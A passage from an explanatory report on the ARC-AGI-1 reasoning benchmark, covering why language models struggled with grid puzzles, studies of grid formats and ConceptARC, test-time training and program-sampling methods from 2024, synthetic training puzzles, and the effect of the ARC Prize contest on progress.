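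The other half of the tasks is better evidence of real difficulty, since none of the 913 teams solved any of them. When ARC Prize later built ARC-AGI-2, it removed or redesigned evaluation tasks that were too easy to solve by brute force (Land, 2026, *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*).

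## Why did larger language models not solve the puzzles?

Larger language models did better on ARC-AGI-1 than smaller ones, but the gains were modest. GPT-3 solved nothing, and the best base model on ARC Prize's 2024 leaderboard solved 14% of the semi-private tasks. Chollet argues that a trained model can only retrieve patterns it has already learned and cannot combine them into a rule for a new puzzle. Other researchers think the models misread the grids, which are given to them as text. Experiments give some support to both explanations, though the most detailed experiments used GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

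### How a grid becomes text

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, short chunks such as a word or a few digits. To show it a grid, researchers write out the cells row by row, with a line break after each row. The orange cross from pair 1 of task 0ca9ddb6 appears below, first laid out in rows, then as the sequence the model receives, with a slash for each line break. A dot again stands for a black cell, which the model receives as a 0.

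```
. . . . . . 7 . .
. . . . . 7 1 7 .
. . . . . . 7 . .

. . . . . . 7 . . / . . . . . 7 1 7 . / . . . . . . 7 . .
```

The orange cells (7) to the left and right of the blue cell (1) are still next to it in the sequence. The ones above and below it are ten places away, because eight other numbers and a line break come between them. The yellow cells diagonal to the task's red cell are nine or eleven places from it.

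In a grid *w* cells wide, the cell directly below another comes *w* + 1 places later in the text, and the two diagonal neighbours below come *w* and *w* + 2 places later. In a grid 30 cells wide, for example, the cell directly below comes 31 places later. Because these distances change with the grid's width, the model has to compute them for each width.

Writing a grid as text breaks up objects in the same way. Five red cells in a row become "2 2 2 2 2", which is easy to spot, but five red cells in a column become separate 2s with parts of other rows between them. A simple program could rebuild the grid from the text alone, but the model has to do something equivalent without being shown how. Vahdati and colleagues write that the small grids and few colours are meant to minimise perceptual difficulty. That probably works better for people looking at a picture than for a model reading digits.

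The model also has to write its answer as text, one piece at a time, and a single wrong cell costs it the task. If it gets each cell right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, it gets a whole grid of *n* cells right with probability *p* to the power of *n*:

| Chance of getting one cell right | 81 cells | 235 cells | 900 cells |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 44% | 9% | 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 92% | 79% | 41% |

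The grids in task 0ca9ddb6 have 81 cells, the average output in the public evaluation set has 235, and the maximum is 900. These numbers are only a rough guide, because real errors are not independent and long runs of black cells are easy to copy. Still, they show that a model could find the right rule and fail because of occasional errors.

### Direct prompting from GPT-3 to o1-preview

In direct prompting, a researcher gives the model the demonstration pairs and the test input as text and asks for the output grid. Chollet and colleagues report that GPT-3 scored 0% on the public evaluation set this way. In 2024, ARC Prize gave four newer models the same prompt and one attempt per test grid:

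| Model | Semi-private set | Public evaluation set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google's Gemini 1.5 | 4.5% | 8% |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o | 5% | 9% |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 21% |
| OpenAI's o1-preview | 18% | 21% |

Of the four, only o1-preview was a reasoning model. It did no better than Claude on the public tasks, and its four-point lead on the semi-private set could easily be chance, because that set has just 100 tasks.

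All four models scored higher on the public tasks than on the semi-private ones. Their training data may have included some of the public answers, or the semi-private tasks may be harder.

Chollet, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2024), sums up the four years between GPT-3 and GPT-4o as a rise from 0% to 5%. This understates the progress, because GPT-3's score comes from the public set, where GPT-4o scored 9% and Claude 21%. Even so, a rise from 0% to 21% in four years is slow compared with what the same models achieved elsewhere.

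Chollet and colleagues also write that no system that predicts the output grid directly with fixed weights had scored above 11%. Their table lists Claude at 14%, so the 11% may refer to the private set, on which commercial models can't be tested. By either figure, the best language models of 2024 did worse with direct prompting than icecuber's program had on the private tasks in 2020.

These scores measure models' performance when they answer directly. GPT-4o did far better when a researcher used it to write programs for each puzzle, as the next section explains.

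### GPT-4 on simpler puzzles

A low score on ARC-AGI-1 does not show what went wrong, because each task combines several ideas and many are hard for people too. Arseny Moskvichev, Victor Odouard and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute therefore made easier puzzles in the same format, each about one basic concept. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* describes their collection, which covers 16 concepts, with ten tasks per concept and three test grids per task, for a total of 480 test grids. A solver that understands a concept such as "inside and outside" should solve most of the 30 test grids for that concept, however different they look.

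The researchers gave the tasks to 415 people, to the two best programs from the 2020 contest and to GPT-4, all with three guesses per test grid. GPT-4 received the grids as digits separated by spaces. The table shows half of the concepts and the average over all 16:

| Concept | People | Icecuber's program | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Centre | 94% | 50% | 33% |
| Horizontal and vertical | 91% | 43% | 27% |
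| Order | 83% | 27% | 27% |
| Copy | 94% | 23% | 23% |
| Count | 88% | 60% | 13% |
| Inside and outside | 91% | 57% | 10% |
| Extend to boundary | 93% | 77% | 7% |
| Extract objects | 86% | 43% | 3% |
| Average of all 16 | 91% | 51% | 19% |

The human average of 91% is not comparable with the 64.2% for ARC-AGI-1's evaluation tasks. The puzzles behind the 91% were easier, and the researchers excluded 67 people who failed very simple tasks or gave empty or nonsensical explanations. The 64.2% average includes many people who solved no tasks.

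GPT-4 always answered in the correct format, so its errors were mistakes in solving the puzzles. It scored lowest on concepts that involve following lines or picking out objects, as one would expect if it had trouble recognizing shapes that span several rows. But "horizontal and vertical" was among its better concepts, which fits that explanation less well. With only 30 test grids per concept, 3% is one correct answer and 20% is six, so the exact order of the concepts doesn't mean much.

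Moskvichev and colleagues contrast these scores with earlier work in which GPT-4 matched or exceeded people on several other kinds of analogy problem. For example, language models had solved some letter-string puzzles, in which a solver sees how one string of letters changes and changes another in the same way. These strings are already one line of text, so a model does not have to reconstruct a picture. It may also have seen more such puzzles in training.

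### Changing only the format

If language models fail because they misread the grids, showing them the same puzzle in a different form should change their score. Xu, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this in *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, using GPT-4 on 50 public training tasks. They chose tasks that ARGA, an object-based search program three of them had built earlier, could already solve with just 15 functions, so these were among the easiest tasks for a machine.

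They first varied how they wrote the cells, using digits or colour words and different separators. They also tried adding two simple ARC-like puzzles with worked, step-by-step solutions to the prompt. GPT-4 solved these numbers of tasks out of 50:

| How each cell appears | Task alone | With two worked examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Digits, no separator | 5 | 9 |
| Digits, vertical bar between cells | 11 | 12 |
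| Colour words, comma between cells | 12 | 13 |
| Colour words, vertical bar between cells | 8 | 13 |

Adding a bar between the digits more than doubled the score in the first column for the same puzzles and model. One likely reason is that digits without a separator can merge into a single token, which hides the individual cells. The better model also made a difference, since GPT-4's predecessor, GPT-3.5, solved at most five of the tasks in any format.

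Even with the best format, GPT-4 left 37 tasks unsolved. It gave correct reasoning for only three of the 13 it solved, and no reasoning for some of the other ten. A correct grid was therefore weak evidence that the model could state the rule.

Xu and colleagues then took tasks with clearly horizontal or vertical objects and rotated them by 90 degrees. Rotation keeps the rule and the number of cells the same, so the puzzle is equally hard in principle, but the text splits a vertical bar across several lines while keeping a horizontal one on a single line. GPT-4 did significantly worse on the vertical versions, which is the most direct evidence for misreading.

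They also designed 1D-ARC, a set of puzzles whose grids have only one row, so every object stays in one piece. GPT-4 did better on these than on the 50 ordinary tasks, but was far from perfect.

Finally, the researchers used ARGA to convert each grid into a description of its objects and gave GPT-4 that description instead of the rows of cells. GPT-4 then solved 23 of the 50 tasks, up from 13, and had near-perfect scores on many types of 1D-ARC puzzle. Nobody had retrained it, and it still had to infer the rule from the same demonstrations, so a better description was enough to remove the obstacle on at least ten tasks.

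Besides helping the model perceive the grids, ARGA decided which cells belong together, which is often part of solving an ARC puzzle. The choice of tasks also favoured the method, because ARGA had already solved all 50 by dividing the grids into the same objects. But Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern on all 400 training tasks, so the selection probably does not explain the whole gain.

### Retrieval or misreading?

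According to Chollet and colleagues, a conventional language model relates new situations to those in its training, with "no adaptation or knowledge recombination at test time". On this view, a larger model stores more patterns, which helps with familiar problems. Each ARC task has its own rule, so the model has no stored solution to retrieve. The researchers conclude that the general ability of the leading AI systems stayed roughly the same from 2020 to early 2024, even as the systems became larger and more skilled.

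*ARC-AGI-3* goes further, saying that base models "cannot generalize to never-seen-before tasks", however elementary. Claude's 14% on unpublished tasks does not necessarily contradict this. The results of the 2020 contest suggest that many of the hidden tasks have short, familiar rules, and a model might solve those by combining patterns very close to ones in its training.

The retrieval explanation accounts less well for the results with object descriptions. GPT-4 solved ten more tasks when Xu and colleagues changed the format, even though the 50 rules had not become more familiar. A list of objects may make retrieval easier because it looks more like ordinary text than rows of digits do. But if "retrieval" covers any case where a model succeeds after a change of wording, it is hard to say what result would count against the explanation.

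In December 2024, Mikel Bober-Irizar analyzed how models' failures vary with grid size and argued that misreading was a cause. The people in LeGris and colleagues' study did no worse on large evaluation grids than on small ones, so if models do worse as grids grow, the trouble probably lies in reading or writing the grid rather than in working out the rule.

Xu and colleagues found mixed evidence for the misreading explanation when they compared the features of tasks GPT-4 solved with those of tasks it failed. GPT-4 was less likely to solve tasks with more coloured cells in the test input, as the explanation predicts. But it was more likely to solve tasks with more coloured cells in the demonstration inputs and outputs, perhaps because they gave it more to learn from. If coloured cells only made grids harder to read, they should have lowered its chance of success there too.

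GPT-4 also did poorly when the grids were tiny. Mini-ARC, a separate collection of puzzles, uses only five-by-five grids, so a cell and the one below it are only six places apart in the text. GPT-4 solved 35 of 149 Mini-ARC tasks, or 23%, compared with 26% of the 50 easy ARC tasks and 20% of all 400 ARC training tasks. The rules differ between the collections, so the scores are not directly comparable.

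Another approach is to give the model a picture. Moskvichev and colleagues point out that people solve these puzzles with a highly evolved visual system, which GPT-4 and the search programs lacked. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) extended the comparison to GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. A picture keeps columns and shapes intact, but a model can still misread it, so a failure on images would not show that the model had seen the puzzle correctly and missed the rule. To distinguish misreading the picture from missing the rule, a researcher would have to check what the model sees, for instance by asking it to list the objects, before asking for the rule.

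The later success of reasoning models does not settle the dispute either. In June 2025, ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* reported that xAI's Grok 3 scored 5.5% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1. Grok 3 Mini, a smaller model that reasons before it answers, scored 16.5% at its low setting for almost the same price, about one cent per task. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* also reported that GPT-4o and two other models without extended reasoning scored much lower than reasoning models on ConceptARC.

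Chollet can cite such results as evidence that models need to adapt while they work on a puzzle. But a chain of thought also lets a model read the puzzle more carefully. It can list the position of every coloured cell, identify five that form a column and correct a miscount. The extra steps could help with reading the puzzle, finding the rule or both.

GPT-4 clearly failed some tasks because it misread them, as the rotated puzzles show. Misreading was probably not the only problem, because GPT-4 still failed 27 of 50 easy tasks after another program had picked out the objects for it. Chollet and colleagues go too far when they attribute the lack of progress on the benchmark simply to a lack of progress towards general intelligence, since the format may have contributed to each failure. There is little evidence on how much misreading contributed to the failures of the larger models that followed.

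### Base models after 2024

*ARC-AGI-3* states that the latest base models still performed poorly on ARC-AGI-1 as of March 2026, but gives no scores with the claim. The June 2025 results include three base models:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1, semi-private set | Cost per task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 3 | 5.5% | $0.0093 |
| Meta's Llama 4 Maverick | 4.4% | $0.0078 |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1-Nano | 0.0% | $0.002 |

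None of these models came near the 14% that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored the year before. GPT-4.1-Nano is a small, cheap model, so its score of zero is unsurprising, but Grok 3 and Llama 4 Maverick were large models from leading companies. These scores support ARC Prize's statement for mid-2025 but are too old to confirm it for March 2026.

The statement has also become harder to test, because companies now sell models whose reasoning can be turned up, down or off. A model with its reasoning turned off has still been trained to reason, so it isn't a base model in the older sense. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% on the games of ARC-AGI-3 with its reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 17.5% on "low", according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

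Unlike a grid puzzle, a game also shows the model the result of each move before it makes the next, and in this test the model could carry notes forward. It can therefore adapt during the game even without extended reasoning between moves. Astra's score shows that a model with its reasoning switched off can now do well on a test designed to be harder than ARC-AGI-1, but it does not contradict the claim that base models do poorly on that earlier test.

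## How did the systems of 2024 adapt to each new puzzle?

The best systems of 2024 adapted to each puzzle while solving it, using its demonstration pairs. Some trained a neural network further on variations of those pairs and then had it predict the answer grid. Others had a language model write thousands of short programs and kept the ones that reproduced the demonstrations. Both methods passed 50% on hidden tasks of ARC-AGI-1, where the record at the end of 2023 had been 33%. Several systems had also been trained on hundreds of thousands of artificial puzzles beforehand, so it is hard to say how new the hidden tasks were to them.

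### Training on the puzzle itself

Test-time training changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, on the demonstration pairs of the task it is about to solve. The team MindsAI brought the method to ARC in 2023, and two of its members, Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman, explain it in *Don’t throw the baby out with the bathwater*. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, describe a similar procedure and test its parts separately. On task 0ca9ddb6, the puzzle with yellow corners around red cells and orange crosses around blue ones, it works like this:

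1. Hold out one pair. The task has three solved pairs. Covering the output of pair 3 leaves a smaller puzzle with two demonstrations, one test grid and a known answer. Covering pair 1 or pair 2 gives two more such puzzles, and showing the remaining demonstrations in either order makes six.
2. Multiply the puzzles. Rotating and reflecting a grid gives eight versions, including the original, so six puzzles become 48. Swapping colours throughout a puzzle gives many thousands more.
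3. Update the weights. The model predicts the covered output of each practice puzzle, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights so that the correct digits become more likely.
4. Predict. The model receives the real test grid together with all three demonstrations, in several orientations, and predicts an output for each.
5. Undo and vote. The software turns every prediction back to the original orientation and submits the two most frequent grids.

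The colour swaps change the puzzle more than the rotations do. Here is the pattern around the red cell before and after one such swap, where 3 stands for green:

```
original       colours swapped
4 . 4          6 . 6
. 2 .          . 3 .
4 . 4          6 . 6
```

In the swapped puzzle, a green cell gets magenta corners. A model that has only memorised "red cells get yellow corners" will fail it, so the practice rewards reading the colours from the demonstrations.

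Akyürek and colleagues train on at most 250 practice puzzles per task, going through them twice. They keep the original weights fixed and train a small set of extra ones, called an adapter, for each task, whereas MindsAI updates all the weights. Training and prediction took Akyürek and colleagues about 12 hours for 100 tasks on one high-end graphics processor, or about seven minutes per task.

Cole and Osman point out that voting works because there are many possible wrong grids and only one correct grid. Suppose the model predicts eight versions of the test grid. Five predictions are correct once the software has turned them back, and the other three each have a different cell wrong. The correct grid then gets five votes and each wrong grid gets one.

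Rotation may also help with misreading, because a column that the text breaks up becomes an unbroken row after a quarter turn.

The ARChitects, who scored 53.5% on the private set, also used test-time training. According to Chollet and colleagues, they chose between candidate answers by how stable each was under such transformations. The title of the team's paper, *Product of Experts with LLMs* (2025), refers to multiplying the probabilities that several models give to the same answer. Multiplying favours an answer that is plausible in every orientation. An answer with a probability of 0.5 in each of four orientations gets 0.5⁴, or about 0.06, while one with 0.9 in three orientations and 0.01 in the fourth gets about 0.007.

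### What each step contributes

Cole and Osman measured how the steps affected results on the 100 private tasks, with two hours of computing on one older graphics processor. They used three sizes of LongT5, a Google language model, each first trained on ARC-like puzzles.

| Model | Direct prediction | With voting | With test-time training and voting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medium, full puzzle training | 5 | 13 | 39 |
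| Small, about 10% of the puzzle training | 0 | 5 | 12 |
| Large, about 10% of the puzzle training | 10 | 18 | 26 |

Test-time training made the biggest difference to the medium model, adding 26 tasks to the 13 it solved with voting alone. The large model did better than the medium one without test-time training but solved 13 fewer tasks with it. The large model may have run short of time, since larger models train more slowly. Cole and Osman doubt that this is the whole explanation, because the small model also gained less than the medium one. They think extensive training on similar puzzles prepares a model to learn quickly from a new puzzle.

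A later version of MindsAI's system reached 55.5% on the private set, the highest score of the 2024 contest. (Cole and Osman give 58%, which may come from a run outside the contest.) The team did not publish that version, so the table is the best available evidence of how it worked.

Akyürek and colleagues tested their method with one part left out at a time, using 80 tasks from the public evaluation set and a small version of Llama, Meta's freely available language model. Without special preparation, the model solved none of the tasks.

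| Version of the method | Tasks solved, of 80 |
| --- | --- |
| Complete | 29 |
| Training only on the held-out output, not on those of the other pairs | 26 |
| One adapter for all tasks | 22 |
| Single pairs instead of small puzzles | 18 |
| No rotations, reflections or colour swaps | 13 |
| No test-time training | 5 |

The paper reports the overall gain as a rise from 5% to 29%, but it gives the other results as numbers of tasks, and 29 of 80 tasks would be 36%. The researchers also tuned their settings on these 80 tasks, so the results may slightly overstate how well the complete method works. A difference of three tasks could be due to chance.

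The two largest losses came from changes to the practice material. When the model trained on single pairs, it practised turning a particular input into a particular output. The small puzzles made it infer the rule from other pairs first, as it must for the real test grid. A single adapter probably did worse because all the puzzles look alike as text, so the rule of one can interfere with the rule of another.

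On all 400 public evaluation tasks, test-time training and voting together raised a larger Llama model's score from 18.3% to 47.1%. Li and colleagues tested the two steps separately on the same tasks, using a model they had trained to predict grids. Each step helped on its own, but test-time training helped more. The model scored 29.1% with neither, 35.3% when it ranked its answers under several transformations, 39.3% with test-time training, and 43% with both.

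The method is also useful outside ARC. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks that are mostly in words, Akyürek and colleagues used it to raise a model's average score from 50.5% to 57.8%. The improvement was greatest on tasks with a regular structure, such as closing brackets in the right order. But the score fell from 85.7% to 80.4% on evaluating logical expressions, which takes several steps of calculation.

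### Thousands of programs per puzzle

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, got a similar improvement without changing any weights. As he explains in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, he had GPT-4o write around 8,000 Python programs per puzzle, using a prompt that included examples of meticulous step-by-step reasoning. His software ran each program on the demonstration inputs and kept the programs that produced the right outputs.

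A program for task 0ca9ddb6 could look like this:

```
def transform(grid):
    out = [row[:] for row in grid]          # start with a copy
    for r in range(len(grid)):
        for c in range(len(grid[0])):
            if grid[r][c] == 2:             # red: yellow corners
                for i, j in [(-1,-1), (-1,1), (1,-1), (1,1)]:
                    out[r+i][c+j] = 4
            if grid[r][c] == 1:             # blue: orange sides
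                for i, j in [(-1,0), (1,0), (0,-1), (0,1)]:
                    out[r+i][c+j] = 7
    return out
```

GPT-4o might not write this on its first attempt. An early program could paint all eight cells around the red one yellow, as icecuber-style operations did, which leaves four extra yellow cells on pair 1. Greenblatt's system showed GPT-4o the outputs of its more promising failed programs and prompted it to revise them, which here would mean deleting four positions from a list.

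Icecuber's program could only combine operations that its author had thought of, whereas Python can express any rule. GPT-4o also writes programs to suit the picture instead of trying every combination. It therefore needs far fewer candidates than icecuber's search, but each takes far more computation to produce.

A program that reproduces the demonstrations can still give a wrong answer. The program above reproduces all three pairs, but it has a bug. If a red cell is in the top row, the row above it is numbered −1, which in Python means the last row, so yellow cells appear at the bottom of the grid. In an experiment with a similar method, Li and colleagues found that about 9% of the programs that fitted the demonstrations gave a wrong test output. A vote among the fitting programs would remove roughly half of these errors.

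Greenblatt's 50% and the 42% to 43% in ARC Prize's records come from different tests. He measured the 50% on a subset of the public evaluation tasks, separate from the 100 he had used to develop the method. ARC Prize lists 42% for the public evaluation set and 43% for the 100 semi-private tasks. The number of programs may explain part of the difference, since ARC Prize reports that the 43% run used 2,048 per task. But LeGris and colleagues associate the 42% with about 8,000, so the choice of tasks probably mattered too.

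Jeremy Berman, who ran a start-up called Params, read Greenblatt's post and wondered whether the leading models already had the understanding that the puzzles require. *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* describes his method, which he calls "Evolutionary Test-time Compute". Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes a first generation of Python functions, the software scores them on the demonstration pairs, and the best ones go into the prompt for the next generation.

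On the example task, one function might draw the yellow corners correctly but omit the orange crosses, while another gets only the crosses right. Claude can then combine the two functions. Unlike the genetic algorithm of the 2020 runner-up, Claude can choose a change because it fits the picture.

Berman's system scored 53.6% on the semi-private set. Claude alone had scored 14%, according to ARC Prize. He later replaced the Python functions with instructions in English, as the full title of *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* indicates.

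These results weaken the view that language models could only retrieve stored solutions. With the same weights, GPT-4o scored 5% on the semi-private tasks when it answered directly and 43% when Greenblatt used it to write programs. It must have been able to write a suitable program for many of the puzzles it had failed when answering directly. But it needed up to thousands of tries, and ordinary software had to check which programs worked.

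Chollet and colleagues estimate that a system like Greenblatt's would need to generate about 100 million programs per task to reach 85%, which would cost millions of dollars for 100 tasks. *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* raises the question of how much brute-force computation a method can use before it violates the spirit of the test. Greenblatt's actual run seems well within that spirit because it depended on good guesses, but a run with 100 million programs per task would be harder to defend.

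### Why two methods solved more than one

Induction means stating a rule and then applying it, as Greenblatt's and Berman's programs do, while transduction means predicting the output grid directly. Li and colleagues compared the two by training two copies of the same Llama model on the same artificial puzzles, one to write the Python program behind each puzzle and the other to predict the grid.

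On the 400 public evaluation tasks, the program writer solved 38% and the grid predictor 43%. Together they solved 56.75%. In numbers of tasks:

| | Tasks solved, of 400 |
| --- | --- |
| Writing programs | 152 |
| Predicting grids | 172 |
| Both together | 227 |

The grid predictor solved 172 tasks on its own, and the combination solved 55 more, so the program writer must have solved at least 55 tasks that the grid predictor did not. By the same arithmetic, the grid predictor must have solved at least 75 that the program writer did not.

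Any two models will differ a little by chance, so Li and colleagues trained many copies from different random starting points. Models that wrote programs tended to solve the same tasks as each other, and so did models that predicted grids, but the overlap between the two kinds was much smaller.

The methods also work well together because a program, unlike a predicted grid, can be checked against the demonstrations. The combined system writes up to 20,000 programs. If any of them reproduce every demonstration, it uses their answer; otherwise it uses the predicted grid.

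Models that wrote programs did better on puzzles that require exact calculation, such as counting, or several ideas at once. Those that predicted the answer directly did better on judgements that are easy to see but hard to define, such as whether a shape is more horizontal than vertical. Both kinds of model beat the average person on the 20% of tasks that people found hardest, but did worse than the average person on the 20% that people found easiest.

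Better test-time training removed some of the difference between the methods. Akyürek and colleagues report that Li's original grid predictor solved 42.2% of the tasks that the program writer solved. With their version of test-time training, the same predictor solved 73.5% of them, and its overall score rose to 53%. Adding the program writer raised the score further, to 61.9%.

That combination scored the 47.5% on the semi-private set that is often credited to Akyürek and colleagues. ARC Prize lists it as a joint entry with Li's group, so the score does not measure test-time training alone.

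Chollet and colleagues write that all the top scores of 2024 combined induction and transduction, and that neither alone scored much above 40% in a single submission. This is hard to reconcile with some of the systems. Cole and Osman describe a method that only predicts grids and report that generating code did worse in their early trials. In describing Berman's system, ARC Prize mentions only Python functions. Combining the two approaches clearly helped Li's and Akyürek's groups, but it was probably not the only way to score above 50%.

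### Practising on artificial puzzles

The grid predictors needed far more practice material than Chollet's 400 public training tasks. Michael Hodel, who had written programs to solve all of these tasks, also wrote programs that generate new examples of each task that follow the same rule. His collection is called Re-ARC. For puzzle 0ca9ddb6, such a generator can scatter red and blue cells over any number of grids and draw the correct pattern around each cell.

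Li and colleagues also produced new rules. They wrote 160 programs by hand, called seeds, that each solve one training task and generate inputs for it. Every seed has an English description. Given some of these descriptions, GPT-4 wrote new ones that recombined their ideas. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, then wrote the code for each new puzzle, with similar seeds as examples. The researchers ran the code to make the grids and discarded puzzles with obvious defects, such as a rule that gave different outputs for the same input.

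This produced 200,000 puzzles. Adding earlier batches and 100,000 puzzles from Re-ARC brought the collection to 400,000. With the larger collection, the grid predictor's score before test-time training rose from 19.25% to 29.1%. The ARChitects also used Li's data. MindsAI used Re-ARC and its own generators, and Cole and Osman call substantial training on ARC puzzles "indispensable" for their best results.

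Adding training puzzles did not always help. Akyürek and colleagues had GPT-4 and GPT-4o write 6,426 puzzle generators, but their system did better after test-time training when they left the generated puzzles out of its training. The researchers could find no simple rule behind some of these puzzles.

Chollet's formula counts a model's experience with 400,000 similar puzzles against it, even if that experience raises its score. Li and colleagues raise this objection themselves, asking "Are we cheating by training on 400k synthetic problems?" They reply that their real training data are the 160 seeds and that the rest is computation done in advance. On this view, their system learns from few examples but uses a lot of computing power.

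The reply is only partly convincing, because GPT-4 supplied information as well as the seeds. It had its own knowledge of what a sensible puzzle looks like, learned from vast amounts of text. When Li and colleagues used GPT-4 instead of GPT-4o-mini to write the descriptions for 100,000 puzzles, the program writer's score rose from 11.1% to 18.8%. The number of seeds was the same, so the improvement must have come from the stronger model.

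The gap between public and hidden tasks is another reason for caution:

| System | Method | Public evaluation | Hidden tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The ARChitects | predicting grids | 72.5% | 53.5% (private) |
| Akyürek and Li's groups | both | 62.8% | 47.5% (semi-private) |
| Berman | writing programs | 58.5% | 53.6% (semi-private) |
| Greenblatt | writing programs | 42% | 43% (semi-private) |

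The two entries that relied on artificial puzzles scored 19 and 15 points lower on hidden tasks than on public ones. Berman's system scored five points lower and Greenblatt's one point higher. ARC Prize treats a gap of more than ten points between the public and semi-private sets as a sign of overfitting, or fitting the public tasks too closely. Akyürek and colleagues suggest instead that the semi-private tasks may differ more from the training material. These results are at most suggestive evidence that systems relying on artificial puzzles lose more points on hidden tasks, because they cover only four systems and the difficulty of the hidden sets is uncertain.

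MindsAI's results are better evidence that the practice puzzles did not already cover the rules of the private tasks. If they had, the fully trained model should have solved many of those tasks directly, but it solved five, or 13 with voting. It reached 39 only after training on the private tasks' demonstrations. The practice seems to have given the model common concepts and a bias towards simple rules, but it still had to adapt them to each task.

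Greenblatt and Berman did not train their models on artificial puzzles, and Berman still scored about as well as the ARChitects, so passing 50% did not require a large set of such puzzles. But the models they used, GPT-4o and Claude, had already been trained on enormous amounts of data, and outsiders cannot check how many ARC-like puzzles that data contained.

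## Did the million-dollar prize cause the gains of 2024?

The prize probably helped, but more by drawing attention to the puzzles than by offering money. During ARC Prize's five-month contest in 2024, the best score on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 rose from 33% to 55.5%. But the team behind that score had been using its method since 2023, and people on a second leaderboard, which paid nothing, reached almost the same level. The money had a clearer effect on sharing, since most of the top teams published their code to qualify for a prize, and later entrants built on it.

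### The terms of the contest

Mike Knoop and Chollet ran ARC Prize 2024 from 11 June to 10 November. Entrants submitted their programs to Kaggle, the site that had hosted the 2020 contest. Each program had 12 hours to attempt the 100 private tasks, about seven minutes each, on a machine with a single P100, a graphics processor from 2016. Chollet and colleagues estimated that each entry used about $10 of computing. The machine had no internet connection, so entrants could not use models such as GPT-4o and Claude, but they could use freely available ones such as Llama.

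The organisers advertised more than $1 million, but most of it depended on someone scoring 85% on the test. The grand prize for doing so was $500,000 at first. The organisers had promised to increase it if nobody had beaten the benchmark after three months, and in September they raised it to $600,000 (ARC Prize, 2024). The five best teams that published their code shared $50,000, including $25,000 for first place. The best papers received $75,000, whatever their systems scored. Nobody reached 85%, so the organisers paid out about $125,000, plus some smaller awards to runners-up.

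A second leaderboard, ARC-AGI-Pub, opened in late June for systems built on commercial models. It offered no prizes. Entries could spend up to $10,000, about 1,000 times as much as on Kaggle, and ARC Prize tested them on the semi-private tasks. According to *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*, ARC Prize set aside $150,000 for checking results and would repay entrants up to $2,500 of the cost of verifying a new high score.

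### Fifty times the money, 1.6 times the teams

| Contest | Prize money | Teams | Entries | Best private score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | $20,000 | 913 | – | 20.6% |
| 2023 | $100,000 | about 300 | – | 33% |
| 2024 | over $1 million | 1,430 | 17,789 | 55.5% |
| 2025 | over $1 million | 1,455 | 15,154 | 24% (on the harder ARC-AGI-2) |

Prize money was about 50 times higher in 2024 than in 2020, but only 1.6 times as many teams took part. Even that ratio overstates the prize's effect on participation, because the 2020 contest lasted three months and the 2024 contest five. On 17 September 2024, just over three months after the launch, ARC Prize counted 921 teams, eight more than in the whole 2020 contest.

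One reason may be that the prize money teams could realistically expect to win had grown much less than the advertised sum. The grand prize required a score of 85%, so a team hoping for 40% could not expect any of it. For scores below 85%, the 2024 contest paid $50,000, only two and a half times the $20,000 paid in 2020.

The increase looks larger if 2023 is the starting point. Mike Knoop's launch announcement, *ARC Prize* (2024), says that 300 teams attempted the puzzles in 2023. By that count, almost five times as many teams entered in 2024, when the prize was ten times as large. But the 2023 contest was not on Kaggle, which has a large community of regular competitors, so the return to Kaggle probably accounts for some of the difference.

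Few of the teams were serious contenders. Eleven days after the launch, ARC Prize's *Community Newsletter 1* (2024) reported 4,406 entrants on Kaggle but only 183 teams. By mid-September, anyone could download a published program that scored 26%, and only 17 of the 921 teams had scored higher, including four that had reached 30%.

Chollet and colleagues call the unclaimed grand prize "strong evidence that the solution does not yet exist". The evidence is weaker than the number of entries suggests, because so few teams were competitive. It also applies only to systems that could run within the contest's limits. Less than six weeks after the contest closed, OpenAI's o3 passed 85% on the semi-private tasks, using far more computing power than the contest allowed.

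Team counts also leave out organisations that worked on the puzzles without entering. Chollet and colleagues knew of at least seven, each with more than $1 million in funding, including the start-ups Agemo, Symbolica and Tufa Labs. They had also heard from several large companies with new internal projects. Knoop said that some large laboratories had tried the puzzles before the prize, so not all of this interest was new. A first prize of $25,000 would hardly have changed the plans of a company with a budget in the millions. The grand prize might have, but the publicity from solving a famous test was probably worth more to it.

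### Five months against three and a half years

The record on the private tasks rose by about 12 points between the 2020 contest and the end of 2023, or roughly 0.3 points a month. During the 2024 contest it rose by about 4.5 points a month. MindsAI held the record throughout that year:

| Date | MindsAI's score |
| --- | --- |
| End of 2023 | 33% |
| Launch, 11 June 2024 | 34% |
| 21 June | 39% |
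| 22 July | 43% |
| 17 September | 46% |
| Close, 10 November | 55.5% |

About two-fifths of the rise after the launch came in the first six weeks, and five points came in the first eleven days. The prize is very unlikely to have led MindsAI to invent a new method that quickly. The team was already using test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights on each new puzzle. It may have had improvements ready that it could now test, or it may have worked harder because it knew a contest was coming.

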